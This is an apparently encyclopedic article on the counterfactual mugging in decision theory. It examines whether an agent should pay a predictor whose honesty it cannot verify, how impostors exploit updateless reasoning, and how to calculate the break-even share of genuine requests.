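# Impostor predictors in the counterfactual mugging: when to pay on a claim that cannot be checked

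## The counterfactual mugging and how a con artist can imitate it

The counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A being called Omega, which can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the person $10,000, but only if it predicts that they would have handed over the $100 after tails. The puzzle is whether to pay after tails, when the person can no longer win the $10,000. Philosophers and AI researchers use the problem to distinguish theories of rational choice that agree in ordinary cases.

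But anyone can tell Omega's story. A person who would pay Omega might also pay a con artist who has no coin, no ability to predict and no $10,000. Whether to pay Omega is therefore a separate question from whether to pay someone who claims to be Omega when the listener cannot check the claim.

### Nesov's problem

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on an online forum about rationality. Omega turns up unannounced, says it has just tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks for $100. Nesov stipulates that paying changes nothing else in the world, that the deal is unique, and that the listener will never see Omega again, so there is no reputation to build. He also makes the coin deterministic, so that a believer in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics cannot count on a copy in another world collecting the prize.

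From inside the tails branch, then, the $100 buys nothing. Nesov's case for paying starts before the toss, with a comparison of policies. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does for each thing it might observe. If the policy is to refuse, Omega foresees this, pays nothing after heads and collects nothing after tails, for an expected gain of $0. If the policy is to pay, the expected gain is

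½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $5,000 − $50 = $4,950.

Nesov points out that a person with advance notice could settle the matter by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega. According to the reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where he posted the problem, people generally agree that anyone who can commit beforehand should do so. The dispute is about people who had no such chance, like Nesov's listener, who meets Omega only after the toss.

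One reader of the original post tried to make paying feel natural by describing the other branch, where Omega apologizes for keeping the $10,000 because it simulated the request and the listener refused. The listener, this reader argued, would surely wish they were the sort of person who pays. Another reader answered by swapping the amounts. Suppose Omega apologizes for keeping $100 because it predicted that the listener would refuse to hand over $10,000. The regret is just as real, but the policy of paying is now worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10,000 = −$4,950. So regret in one branch does little to show that paying is right. The argument depends on the expected value over both branches, and on whether an agent should still care about that value after seeing the coin.

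A third reader offered a more everyday case. A lottery sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain. Your friend buys one for you while you are out, picks the loser, and asks for his $100 back. Several people thought you owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that the friend's future favors are worth having, which is a separate reason to pay him. Nothing in the story suggests that he would have kept a winning ticket if you were unwilling to pay for a losing one. Omega is not your friend, and it gives you the prize only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing.

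### Which theories recommend paying

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before taking its observations into account. Here the prior gives heads and tails ½ each. On hearing the request, an ordinary reasoner raises the probability of tails to 1 and then chooses. An updateless agent is just as sure that the coin landed tails, but it still follows the policy that looks best from its prior, judging each policy by its results under both heads and tails.

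Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act only by its effects. Handing over $100 loses the agent $100 and cannot change the coin flip or the prediction, so a CDT agent refuses. According to LessWrong's entry, an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks acts by how good the news of each would be, also refuses. An agent that already knows the coin landed tails learns nothing from paying except that it is $100 poorer.

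An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, pays in the counterfactual mugging. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the theory as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. They also give a card game that they consider equivalent to the mugging but that doesn't require a superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it. Her opponent, who is good at reasoning about her, then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent can infer from her silence that a card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, *p* stays at ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the deal, she would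 therefore want to commit to silence. Once she has drawn a low card, keeping that commitment loses her 25 cents that she could have saved by showing it, and silence would have helped her only if the card had been high.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is harder to characterize. It treats a choice as fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a formula in which an agent that has observed something considers what would follow if its procedure returned each possible action on that observation, without first discarding the worlds where the observation never occurred. In the mugging, the output "pay, on hearing tails" has a one-half prior probability of costing $100 and a one-half prior probability of earning $10,000, because Omega's prediction tracks the same output. Paying therefore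 has an expected value of $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

Other formulas are also called FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) calls FDT a generalization of UDT and gives a formula with no separate input for observations, only the agent's probabilities and her map of what depends on what. Under this formula, the agent pays if she uses her prior probabilities, but keeps her money if she has already updated on tails, because the heads branch then has no weight. Soares and Levinstein note that their favored version differs in ways that do not matter for their own examples, and refer the reader to Dai. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise mention in a footnote that they prefer a version in which agents choose whole policies. An agent following FDT in the form its authors prefer therefore pays, but an agent following another formula published under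 that name may not.

The answer given by timeless decision theory (TDT), FDT's forerunner, is even less clear. LessWrong's entry lists it as undefined. The first answer to *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* was that the theory is underspecified, and that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay while others doubted it. Another reply correctly calculated that paying is worth $4,950 to the agent's past self and −$100 to its present self, but this restates the original disagreement.

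A CDT agent refuses to pay either Omega or a con artist posing as Omega. The con artist's possible victims are the agents that would pay the real Omega.

### The honesty clause

Nesov stipulated that Omega is "absolutely honest and trustworthy, no word-twisting", and that people know this. Both conditions are needed, because Omega's honesty makes the story true and the listener's knowledge of that honesty justifies using ½ and $10,000 in the calculation. If Omega were honest but the listener didn't know it, the offer would still have an expected value of $4,950, but the listener would have no way to recognize it as real.

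The clause is easy to lose in retelling. LessWrong's current entry gets the same effect by having the narrator state as fact that Omega is a perfect predictor and that it flips a coin. An older version, LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, keeps Omega's speech but drops the guarantee. Omega appears, says that it tossed a coin and describes the $10,000, and the reader has to decide whether to pay. From the text alone, the reader knows only that something named Omega showed up, told a story and wants $100. Readers who know the genre supply the missing guarantee, but someone who receives the request in real life has no narrator to vouch for it.

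Without the clause guaranteeing that the speaker is honest, the prior must include worlds in which the speaker is lying. In those worlds, paying costs $100 and earns nothing in any branch, because there was never a heads branch with a prize. The policy of paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950 if the speaker is honest and −$100 if the speaker is lying. How likely the story must be for paying to make sense is a separate calculation.

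A reader of Nesov's post imitated Omega in the comments. The comment begins, "My name is Omega. You may have heard of me," then repeats Nesov's script almost word for word, asking each reader for $100 and expressing regret about the $10,000 each would have received after heads. One person replied that the poster had forgotten to add that readers have sufficient reason to believe everything he says. Another replied only, "I don't believe you." Elsewhere in the thread, a reader checked that Omega was supposed to be trustworthy and said that, if so, they would "of course" hand over the $100. These are jokes, and poor evidence of what anyone does with real money. Still, the comment used nearly the same script as the post but gave readers no reason to believe it.

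### What the request claims, and what an impostor needs

An impostor is someone who tells Omega's story falsely. The story contains several separate claims, and the $4,950 depends on all of them:

- Somebody tossed a coin, and the listener had no reason to expect one side over the other.
- The coin landed tails.
- Omega can work out what the listener would do on hearing the request, even in the branch where it never makes the request.
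- After heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 to the people it predicted would pay.
- Omega settled on these terms without regard to how the coin would fall.

It is easy to overlook that the terms must be independent of the toss. One commenter noted that the coin need not be random to Omega. The toss could be a thousand years away, with Omega foreseeing tails, as long as the listener starts at even odds. Another commenter added that Omega must not have used its foresight in deciding to make the bet. A skilled predictor with a real coin and a real $10,000 would never have to pay if it offered the deal only on coins it knew would land tails.

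The ordinary impostor needs even less equipment than that, only a script and a way to receive $100. It can say "it landed tails" whether or not there is a coin. It doesn't need to predict anything, because it can ask everybody and ignore the refusals. It doesn't need prize money either, because it always reports tails, and no prize is due after tails.

A later thread on the same forum contains both an honest attempt and a fake. In *you have just been counterfactually mugged*, the user CronoDAS played Omega with a die. On a 5 or a 6, CronoDAS would donate $20 to a nonprofit if CronoDAS predicted that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would post a silly comment about himself after any other roll. The die came up 5, and CronoDAS reported making the donation, then rolled again, got a 1, and asked for the comment. Commenters objected to the second roll, with some reason, since a player who keeps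 rolling until a roll permits the request is certain to make it eventually. A user called Omegeirenicon, who described himself as a space brain, replied with a counteroffer. He said he had flipped a coin and it had come up tails, so CronoDAS owed him one upvote; after heads, he would have upvoted everything CronoDAS had ever written. The two requests have the same form, but CronoDAS had at least publicly claimed to have paid out once.

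The same thread contains a properly run trial. A commenter proposed a prize of $20 if the 100th decimal digit of pi, which the commenter did not know, turned out to be 0, and a demand for $1 otherwise. At those stakes, a policy of paying is worth 0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $1 = $1.10. According to a later note, the digit was not 0, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom paid his colleague Anders Sandberg, as Sandberg had predicted. Bostrom knew who was asking, which gave him a partial substitute for Nesov's clause that he would not have had with a stranger.

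### Why the lie never comes to light

After tails, a genuine predictor and an impostor both take the $100, leave, and pay nothing. Waiting doesn't help the payer tell them apart, because nothing further would happen even if the story were true. They differ only in what they would have done after heads, which the payer can't observe because the coin, if there was one, did not land heads.

In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a fee to release an inheritance or a lottery prize that is supposedly on its way. When the money fails to arrive, the swindler has to invent delays and further fees until the victim gives up. The victim eventually finds out, and can complain, warn other people and refuse the next such letter. Someone impersonating Omega, by contrast, promises nothing about the future, so the victim has no broken promise to complain of and may go home believing that the payment was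 wise.

Related problems in decision theory do not have this feature. In Parfit's hitchhiker, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, a driver rescues a dying person from the desert only if she believes that the person will pay her $1,000 in the city. When the payment is due, the person is already in the city, so there is no doubt that the driver kept her side of the deal. LessWrong's entry also describes the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, a variant by Chris Leong and a user named Cousin_it. In this version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who it predicts would also have paid on the other result. Someone who would pay on either result ends up $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands, and an impostor would have to produce the $10,000 on the spot.

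## Whether being cheated by impostors counts against paying

An agent that would pay Omega can lose $100 to an impostor. To judge whether this loss counts against the agent's decision theory, we need to know whether the agent would pay only Omega, whom it knows to be honest, or any stranger who makes the same claim.

### The scam objection

Supporters of paying argue that listeners should honor a commitment they would have made before the coin toss. But nobody offered them the deal then, and one reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* asked why anyone should "stick with an agreement you never made". A stranger is asking for real money now, and listeners have only the stranger's word that a coin was tossed and that they missed a prize. People who hand over money on such terms behave like fraud victims. The argument for paying may even make them easier to cheat, because it gives them a reason to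 ignore the usual warning sign of getting nothing in return.

Another forum user put this in terms of reference classes, the groups of similar cases that people use to judge a new one. The user wrote that making a "rational precommitment" on information you don't possess seems to belong with scams. The user also thought that the problem depended entirely on Omega's extraordinary trustworthiness, and that nobody should optimize for a scenario like that. A listener who accepts this can refuse even without finding a flaw in the argument for paying, on the grounds that strangers who make such arguments are usually after money.

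Omega's story also flatters the listener by saying that an enormously intelligent being has picked them out and studied how they think. Maria Konnikova's *Victims of confidence schemes have something in common* (2016) describes victims who believed an extraordinary story because they thought they were extraordinary themselves. It also repeats a con man's remark that New Yorkers are the best suckers because they think they are wise. These are anecdotes and don't measure which people fall for which cons. Still, the people most likely to pay an Omega impostor are probably those who know enough decision theory to see a reason for paying.

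### Paying only the real Omega

Nesov answered part of this when a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* worried about committing to pay, since some other being might reward people for refusing. He replied that the commitment covers only "exactly the situation I described", in which Omega is honest and the listener knows it. Someone could therefore be fully disposed to pay Omega and still refuse every con artist.

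But a policy assigns acts to observations, and "exactly the situation" includes facts that a listener may be unable to observe. Suppose that an honest predictor and an impostor say the same words to listeners with the same background knowledge. An agent can have a policy of paying both or refusing both, but not of paying only the honest one. Similarly, a shopkeeper who can't detect forgeries can't follow a policy of accepting only genuine banknotes, even after announcing one.

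Feeling certain doesn't help either, because a listener who has fallen completely for an impostor also believes they are in the situation Nesov described. Nesov suggested that an agent could skip precommitments and work out each decision on the spot, choosing what it would have decided earlier. The agent would then reason at a different time, but still from the same observations.

Nesov's reply does work when the agent observes something different from Omega than from an impostor. Suppose Omega had a public record of tossing coins in front of witnesses and paying out after heads. An agent could then pay only the being with that record, and an impostor who couldn't fake it would get nothing. Nesov's listener has evidence this strong by stipulation. So the reply works for listeners who have good evidence of Omega's honesty, but it leaves open whether anyone outside the thought experiment ever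 does. Listeners without such evidence need a single policy for all the beings who might send the same request, and the value of that policy depends on how many of those beings are genuine.

The prize is a hundred times the payment, so paying can be worthwhile on average despite a significant chance of meeting a con man. Two comments on the same post therefore go too far. One objected that if there is a significant chance of mistaking a con man for Omega, "this tendency [to pay] makes you lose on average." The other, from the person arguing for payment, conceded that "all bets are off if you aren't absolutely sure Omega is trustworthy". An updateless agent that knows how common impostors are includes them in its calculation and refuses if there are too many, so it loses on average only if it misjudges how many there are.

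### Why the problem stipulates honesty

The second reply is that the scam objection is beside the point, because the problem assumes a genuine Omega. When a reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* asked how to tell Omega from "a drunk in a bar", another gave this reply, while agreeing that you could tell a drunk to get lost or find him some help. Someone else objected that an agent that does well in this contrived case might do badly in general. The answer was that "When to believe what claims is a completely separate issue", and that the aim was to learn which considerations matter to a decision, not to build an agent for this one situation. The consideration here is whether an agent should give any weight to a branch that it knows did not happen. If the listener also doubts Omega's word, we learn little about this from a refusal, because the doubt alone could have caused it.

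Critics on the forum complained that this kind of stipulation hides a wildly implausible premise and asks the reader to ignore it. One of them, discussing Newcomb's problem, another puzzle about a predictor, said that if Omega turned up tomorrow, he would assume that something else was going on. He would act differently if he had good reason to believe in Omega, but acquiring that belief would radically change his picture of the world, and the story skips over that change. Another user compared such puzzles to asking what a driver would see on turning on the headlights of a car moving at the speed of light. The puzzle might come entirely from a precondition that can't hold. Defenders replied that nobody was predicting that Omega would appear, so its improbability was irrelevant.

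I think the critics are right about intuitions. The commenter who conceded the point about con men also suggested that people refuse Omega partly because their everyday doubts persist even after they are told to set them aside. Elsewhere in the thread, after commenters had raised Omega's demand from $100 to murder, one participant objected that they were more likely to have gone insane than to have really received the offer from Omega. They then tried imagining a world where Omega was familiar and had a long record of keeping its promises, and reported feeling "substantially less uncomfortable". This is one person's introspection, but it suggests that telling people to trust Omega may not have the same effect as giving them a history that would justify that trust.

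The complaint is weaker as an objection to the theory, because the same disagreement arises without a mysterious stranger. According to LessWrong's entry, Garrabrant prefers the card game, in which Alice decides whether to reveal a low card, because the mugging "feels like it is trying to trick you". Alice can see her own card instead of being told a story about a coin, but she still has to decide whether to stick to a policy that now costs her money.

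Alice does have to believe that her opponent can work out her policy, and she could be wrong. Suppose he is bluffing and states a probability of ½ whenever she shows nothing. If she showed her low cards, she would lose nothing half the time and 25 cents the other half, an average of 12.5 cents, whereas always staying silent would lose her 25 cents every time. Her false belief in his skill costs her the difference, 12.5 cents per deal. If they play often, she can test that belief by showing her low cards for a while and seeing whether his estimates change when she is silent, but someone who hears Omega's story only once can't run such a test.

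### How liars cheat agents with other theories

CDT agents can still fall for other kinds of fraud. Suppose a stranger asks for $100 today and promises to send $10,000 next week. If the promise is honest, paying would cause the $10,000 to arrive, so a CDT agent that cares only about expected money pays whenever it thinks the promise has more than a 1% chance of being kept. If the stranger is lying, the agent loses $100. EDT and UDT agents can fall for the same promise.

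Other lies harm EDT and UDT agents but not CDT agents. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets out two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. EDT, UDT and FDT agents take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already inside.

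Suppose the predictor is a fake who can't predict anything and always leaves the closed box empty. One-boxers, who take only the closed box, get nothing and miss out on $1,000. The CDT agent takes both boxes and gets the $1,000. The fake has little to gain from this, since he has to bring the $1,000, gains nothing when a one-boxer leaves it behind, and loses it to anyone who takes both boxes. An Omega impostor, by contrast, brings no money and collects $100 from each victim.

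The table shows what agents do when they believe the lie.

| Lie | CDT agent | EDT agent | Updateless agent | When the victim can find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay $100 and I'll send $10,000 next week" | Loses $100 | Loses $100 | Loses $100 | Next week |
| Fake Newcomb predictor | Takes the $1,000 | Gives up $1,000 | Gives up $1,000 | On opening the closed box |
| Impostor in the counterfactual mugging | Keeps its $100 | Keeps its $100 | Loses $100 | Perhaps never |

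### False beliefs and true beliefs

Every loss in the table requires a false belief. The CDT agent thinks the money is coming, the one-boxer thinks the predictor can predict, and the updateless agent thinks it could have won a prize if the coin had landed heads. If they learn the truth before acting, their theories recommend keeping the money. A decision theory takes an agent's probabilities and recommends an act, so when better probabilities would have prevented a loss, the fault lies in how the agent formed its beliefs. A loss that an agent suffers despite accurate beliefs is better evidence against its theory.

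Beliefs can be accurate without being certain. Suppose an agent correctly judges that enough requests are genuine to make paying worthwhile, and then pays an impostor. It has lost a reasonable bet, much as a homeowner who buys fire insurance loses the premium if the house doesn't burn down.

An agent can lose money to blackmail even if its beliefs about the secret, the threat and the blackmailer's skill are all true. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting how victims will react, and who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. A CDT agent pays, since losing $1 is much better than ruin. The blackmailer can foresee this, so CDT agents are attractive targets. An FDT agent refuses, and so rarely receives a demand. Following the policy that looked best beforehand makes an agent vulnerable to Omega impostors, but it also protects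 the agent from this kind of blackmail.

Schwarz doesn't accept that this makes FDT correct. He argues that once the demand has arrived, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", and it is insane to accept ruin rather than pay $1. If he wanted an agent that resists blackmail, he could build a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission. His argument depends on judging agents by how well they do in the situation they are in. FDT's supporters also count the situations an agent avoids because of its dispositions.

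The same disagreement applies to the real Omega. After tails, an updateless agent knows everything relevant, pays, and is $100 poorer. If only the tails branch counts, the agent has lost money despite having true beliefs, although its policy has an expected value of $4,950 over both branches. Excusing losses to impostors therefore answers the scam objection, but CDT's supporters can still object to paying an Omega who is telling the truth.

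Yudkowsky and Soares include a similar exception in their claim for FDT. As Schwarz quotes them, FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in dilemmas where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz puts question marks after the condition about beliefs but mostly criticizes the other one. A CDT supporter can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the closed box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz sees no neutral standard by which FDT always wins. The condition about accurate beliefs seems fair to me because it applies equally to every theory. Without it, any advance-fee fraud that fooled a CDT agent would count against CDT.

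Schwarz also imagines someone who punishes FDT agents by offering them only bad options, while offering CDT agents good ones. An engineer building an agent for that world would be wise not to use FDT. One commenter replied that no theory can protect an agent from being punished for following it, so this is hardly a point against FDT. Omega impostors differ from such a punisher because they get nothing from an FDT agent that knows what they are, while the punisher harms FDT agents whatever they believe.

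That is little help to someone who has to set a rule for an agent whose beliefs may be wrong. An agent that pays an Omega impostor may never discover its mistake, and so may pay the next one too. This is a practical reason to be more careful about a policy of paying Omega than about most other bets, though it doesn't show that UDT is false.

### What CDT's protection costs

A CDT agent refuses to pay even when it is certain that the claims about the coin, the prediction and the prize are true, so an impostor with perfectly forged documents would still get nothing from it. Most defenses against fraud work by correcting beliefs, but this one works even if the agent believes the impostor.

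There is one gap in this protection. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out that if Omega predicts people by simulating them, the listener can't be sure of not being the simulation. A simulated listener who pays causes the real one to receive $10,000 after heads. If a CDT agent cares about the real person's money and gives probability *s* to being the simulation, it pays when

*s* × $10,000 > (1 − *s*) × $100,

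which holds when *s* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. An impostor could therefore try adding "you may be my simulation" to the script. Another commenter replied that Omega need not run a simulation that could be mistaken for a person, since checking which decision theory someone follows might be enough. A CDT agent that accepts this has no reason to pay.

CDT protects an agent from impostors, but it also makes the agent refuse the genuine Omega, however good the evidence of Omega's honesty is. The agent therefore gives up a policy worth $4,950 for each fair toss. If genuine predictors never make such offers, the agent loses nothing by refusing. Schwarz thinks that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise in a world like ours, and the counterfactual mugging may well be at least as rare.

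One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gave a similar example from ordinary life, in which friends would hand over $1,000 in a once-in-a-lifetime emergency because they believe we would do the same for them. Another commenter replied that the helper might really need help later, so the benefit isn't purely counterfactual. A CDT agent can value that future help too, so the example is poor evidence that CDT agents miss out.

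A CDT agent may also voluntarily give up its protection against impostors. A commenter who works on AI claimed that any agent that refuses Omega will modify itself to pay. This is plausible if Omega has yet to make its prediction, since becoming a payer before then would cause Omega to offer the prize after heads. But the modified agent would need a way to recognize Omega. The third party in Nesov's contract, who collects $1,000 if the signer refuses to pay, would need one too, because a loosely worded contract could oblige the signer to pay the first con artist who claimed to be Omega.

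## Calculating how likely the story must be before paying makes sense

A CDT agent refuses every request, however many impostors there are. An updateless agent must weigh the prizes it could win from genuine predictors against the money it would lose to impostors. With Nesov's stakes and a predictor as good as Omega, it should pay if more than 1% of the requests it can't tell apart are genuine. The derivation below is this reference's own, but a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* reached the same percentage with a shorter argument.

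### The break-even point

Let *g* be the number of genuine games an agent expects over some period. Each toss of Omega's coin counts as one game, whichever way it lands. Let *f* be the number of false requests the agent expects over the same period that it can't distinguish from Omega's. Fakes the agent can recognize don't count towards *f*, because it can refuse those and still pay Omega.

An agent with a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average from each genuine game and loses $100 to each false request. Its policy is therefore worth

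4,950*g* − 100*f* dollars.

Refusing is worth nothing, so paying is better as long as *f*/*g* is below 4,950/100 = 49.5. The agent breaks even when it meets 49.5 impostors for every game that Omega plays.

This doesn't require a long series of games. Another commenter objected that expected utility "implicitly assumes many trials", whereas Nesov's deal happens only once. But *g* and *f* can be small expectations. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Omega will ever play the game with it, and a 1 in 100 chance that an impostor will ever approach it. Paying is then worth $4.95 − $1 = $3.95.

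### The genuine share

Someone who has just received a request wants to know how likely that request is to be genuine. Omega asks for money only after tails, so *g* games produce only *g*/2 genuine requests. The genuine share, *q*, is the fraction of indistinguishable requests that come from genuine predictors:

*q* = (*g*/2) / (*g*/2 + *f*).

At the break-even point there are 49.5 false requests for every half a genuine one, so *q* is 0.5/50, or 1%. Dividing the value of the policy by the total number of requests gives a simpler rule:

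(4,950*g* − 100*f*) / (*g*/2 + *f*) = 10,000*q* − 100.

Paying is worthwhile when this is positive, which means when *q* is greater than the cost divided by the prize.

The coin does not appear in the rule because it is fair. On average, each genuine request after tails is matched by one full prize after heads. *q* already reflects the fact that Omega asks only after tails, so halving the prize to allow for the 50% chance of heads would discount for the coin twice and wrongly raise the minimum *q* from 1% to 2%. An agent that made this mistake would refuse at a genuine share of 1.5%, and give up an average of $50 per request.

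The figure of about 2% is correct for a different quantity, the genuine fraction of all encounters, including the games where the coin lands heads and Omega asks for nothing. That fraction is *g*/(*g* + *f*), which at the break-even point is 1/50.5, or 1.98%. This is a different way of counting the same mix of predictors and impostors.

The commenter who reached 1% compared an expected payoff of $5,000 with an expected cost of $50, and concluded that one should commit to paying if the probability that Omega is "both right and trustworthy" is at least 0.01. The $50 assumes that the request comes only half the time. This is true of Omega, but an impostor always reports tails, so a payer loses the full $100 in every encounter with one. The 1% threshold is therefore correct for the share of requests that come from Omega, but the threshold for the share of all encounters that are with Omega should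 be about 2%.

Someone else in the thread said they would pay only if there were more than a 2% chance of the same thing happening again. This threshold looks similar, but they were treating the $100 as lost and working out how likely a future game, worth $4,950, must be to make up for it. The threshold has no bearing on how likely the present request is to be genuine.

### Predictors that make mistakes

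Omega predicts perfectly, but a real predictor might not. Suppose that it expects payment from payers with probability *a* and from refusers with probability *b*. Its terms are otherwise the same as Omega's. Refusers now sometimes win the prize by mistake, so paying raises an agent's chance of the prize after heads only by *a* − *b*. The rule becomes: pay when

*q* > cost / ((*a* − *b*) × prize).

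If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the threshold is 100 / (0.2 × 10,000) = 5%. A predictor barely better than a coin toss therefore makes the threshold five times as high, though 5% is still fairly low.

The table shows the average gain or loss from a policy of paying, compared with refusing, for each genuine game.

| Genuine share (*q*) | False requests per genuine game | Perfect predictor | Predictor with *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4 |
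|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | +$4,750 | +$750 |
| 1% | 49.5 | $0 | −$4,000 |
| 0.5% | 99.5 | −$5,000 | −$9,000 |

If the agent knows that the request is genuine, *q* is 1 and paying makes sense whenever *a* − *b* is more than 1%. A commenter on Nesov's post did the equivalent calculation for Newcomb's problem. When the closed box can hold 100 times as much as the open one, taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is more than 50.5% accurate. A predictor that is right about payers 50.5% of the time, and about refusers equally often, has an *a* of 0.505 and a *b* of 0.495, which gives the same 1% difference.

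*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) works through a version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right four times out of five. The open box holds $1 and the closed box may hold $10. People who take only the closed box have a 4/5 chance of $10, for an average of $8. People who take both have a 4/5 chance of $1 and a 1/5 chance of $11, for an average of $3. In the counterfactual mugging, the same predictor would have an *a* of 0.8 and a *b* of 0.2, and the threshold would be about 1.7%.

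A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading, though. One person in the thread planned to try the mugging on friends, but later said they never had. They believed that 59% of their friends would pay. If that guess was correct, they could have been right 59% of the time by predicting that everyone would pay, which is almost as accurate as the 60% predictor above. But *a* and *b* would both be 1, so refusers would win the prize just as often as payers, and nobody would have a reason to pay.

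Another commenter described a "wannabe Omega" that predicts people's choices from what they have written on the forum. It might predict quite well, because people who say they would pay are presumably more likely to pay. But if you posted your comment a month ago, the predictor will read the same comment and make the same prediction whatever you decide now. The commenter advised refusing this predictor's requests but arguing in public that you would pay. For an updateless agent, *a* and *b* have to measure how the prediction depends on the agent's policy. A difference between payers and refusers in general isn't enough, since it might come entirely from what they have said in the past.

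### Unfair coins and risk aversion

A follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, writes the argument for paying as

0.5 × U(−$100) + 0.5 × U(+$10,000) > 0,

where U stands for utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the agent. It then asks where the 0.5s come from. The answer affects the threshold, and so does the shape of U.

Suppose that the coin lands heads with probability *h*, and the predictor is perfect. Each genuine request now stands for *h*/(1 − *h*) prizes, so the agent should pay when

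*q* > (cost / prize) × (1 − *h*)/*h*.

With Nesov's stakes, a coin that lands heads 10% of the time raises the threshold to 9%, and one that lands heads 90% of the time lowers it to 0.11%. In the trial that Bostrom lost, with $1 staked against a one-in-ten chance of $20, the threshold was (1/20) × 9 = 45%, so a stranger making the same offer would need to be genuine nearly half the time for paying to make sense.

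The odds can also make a deal that looks terrible worthwhile, such as the reversed one, where Omega asks for $10,000 and the prize is only $100. A reply to that example pointed out that its value depends on how often Omega asks. If Omega asks for the $10,000 only once in a billion games and otherwise gives $100 to those who would have paid, it is better to be someone who pays. By the formula above, the threshold is then only one in ten million. But at those odds, the listener should normally have received many $100 prizes before the first request. Someone who is asked for $10,000 and has never seen a prize has good reason to doubt the claimed odds.

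So far a dollar won has counted for as much as a dollar lost. For someone who is risk-averse, the threshold for a single fair-coin game is the utility lost by paying $100 divided by the utility gained by winning $10,000. A common model is logarithmic utility, under which doubling your wealth is equally valuable however much you have. The threshold is then 1.05% for a person with $100,000 and 4.4% for a person with $1,000. One commenter thought that $10,000 might be worth less to them than two lots of $100, which would put the threshold above 50%. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is that high only for someone who owns about $112 or less.

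Repeated requests are a bigger problem for people without much money. Suppose someone has $1,000 and faces a genuine share of 2%, twice the threshold for a person who cares only about expected dollars. On average there are 50 requests for every prize, but this person can afford only ten. If requests and prizes arrive at random, the $1,000 has an 82% chance of running out before the first prize. A limit on total payments would be sensible here, even though each payment has a positive expected value.

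People also turn down small bets for reasons that wealth can't easily explain. *Rabin's Paradox* considers someone who refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If expected utility explains the refusal, dollars gained must be worth less than 10/11 as much as dollars lost. If the person would also refuse the bet at every higher level of wealth, this discount compounds until large winnings add almost nothing. In the mugging, no prize could then be worth more to them than about 2,310 times as much as their next dollar, so their threshold for a $100 request could never fall below about 4.3%. Few people probably value money this way. Someone who refuses the bet may simply dislike losing, which is a poor reason to set a 4.3% threshold for an agent that handles many small payments.

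### One program for two cases

A critic of the counterfactual mugging restated it as two programming exercises. In both, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and nothing happens if it prints 0.

- In the first exercise, printing 1 loses you $100.
- In the second, printing 1 gives you an even chance of winning $10,000 or losing $100.

You should print 0 in the first exercise and 1 in the second. The critic mocked Nesov and Yudkowsky for insisting that there must be a single program that does best in both. No program does, unless it receives input that shows which exercise it is in.

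But you may still have to submit one program without knowing which exercise it will face. In that case you need to know how likely each is. If the second exercise has weight *w* and the first has weight 1 − *w*, printing 1 is worth

4,950*w* − 100(1 − *w*),

which is positive when *w* is greater than 100/5,050, or 1.98%. This is the threshold for the share of encounters again, because an impostor's request is a sure loss of $100 and a genuine game is an even bet. A program that prints 1 does worse than it could have against impostors, and a program that prints 0 does worse than it could have against Omega. The weights tell you which of these failures costs more.

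The critic seems to have had a different dispute in mind, about whether to judge the deal as a sure loss, which it is for someone who already knows that Omega's coin landed tails, or as an even bet, which it was before the toss. CDT gives all the weight to the sure loss, and UDT gives it all to the even bet. Counting impostors can't settle that dispute, but an agent that has already adopted UDT still has to decide how much weight to give to impostors, and it can calculate that number.

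### Mistakes in estimating the genuine share

The formulas are only as reliable as the value of *q*, which depends on the agent's prior. Demski and Garrabrant caution that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An earlier self that had never thought of impostors would set *f* to zero, so its later self would pay all of them.

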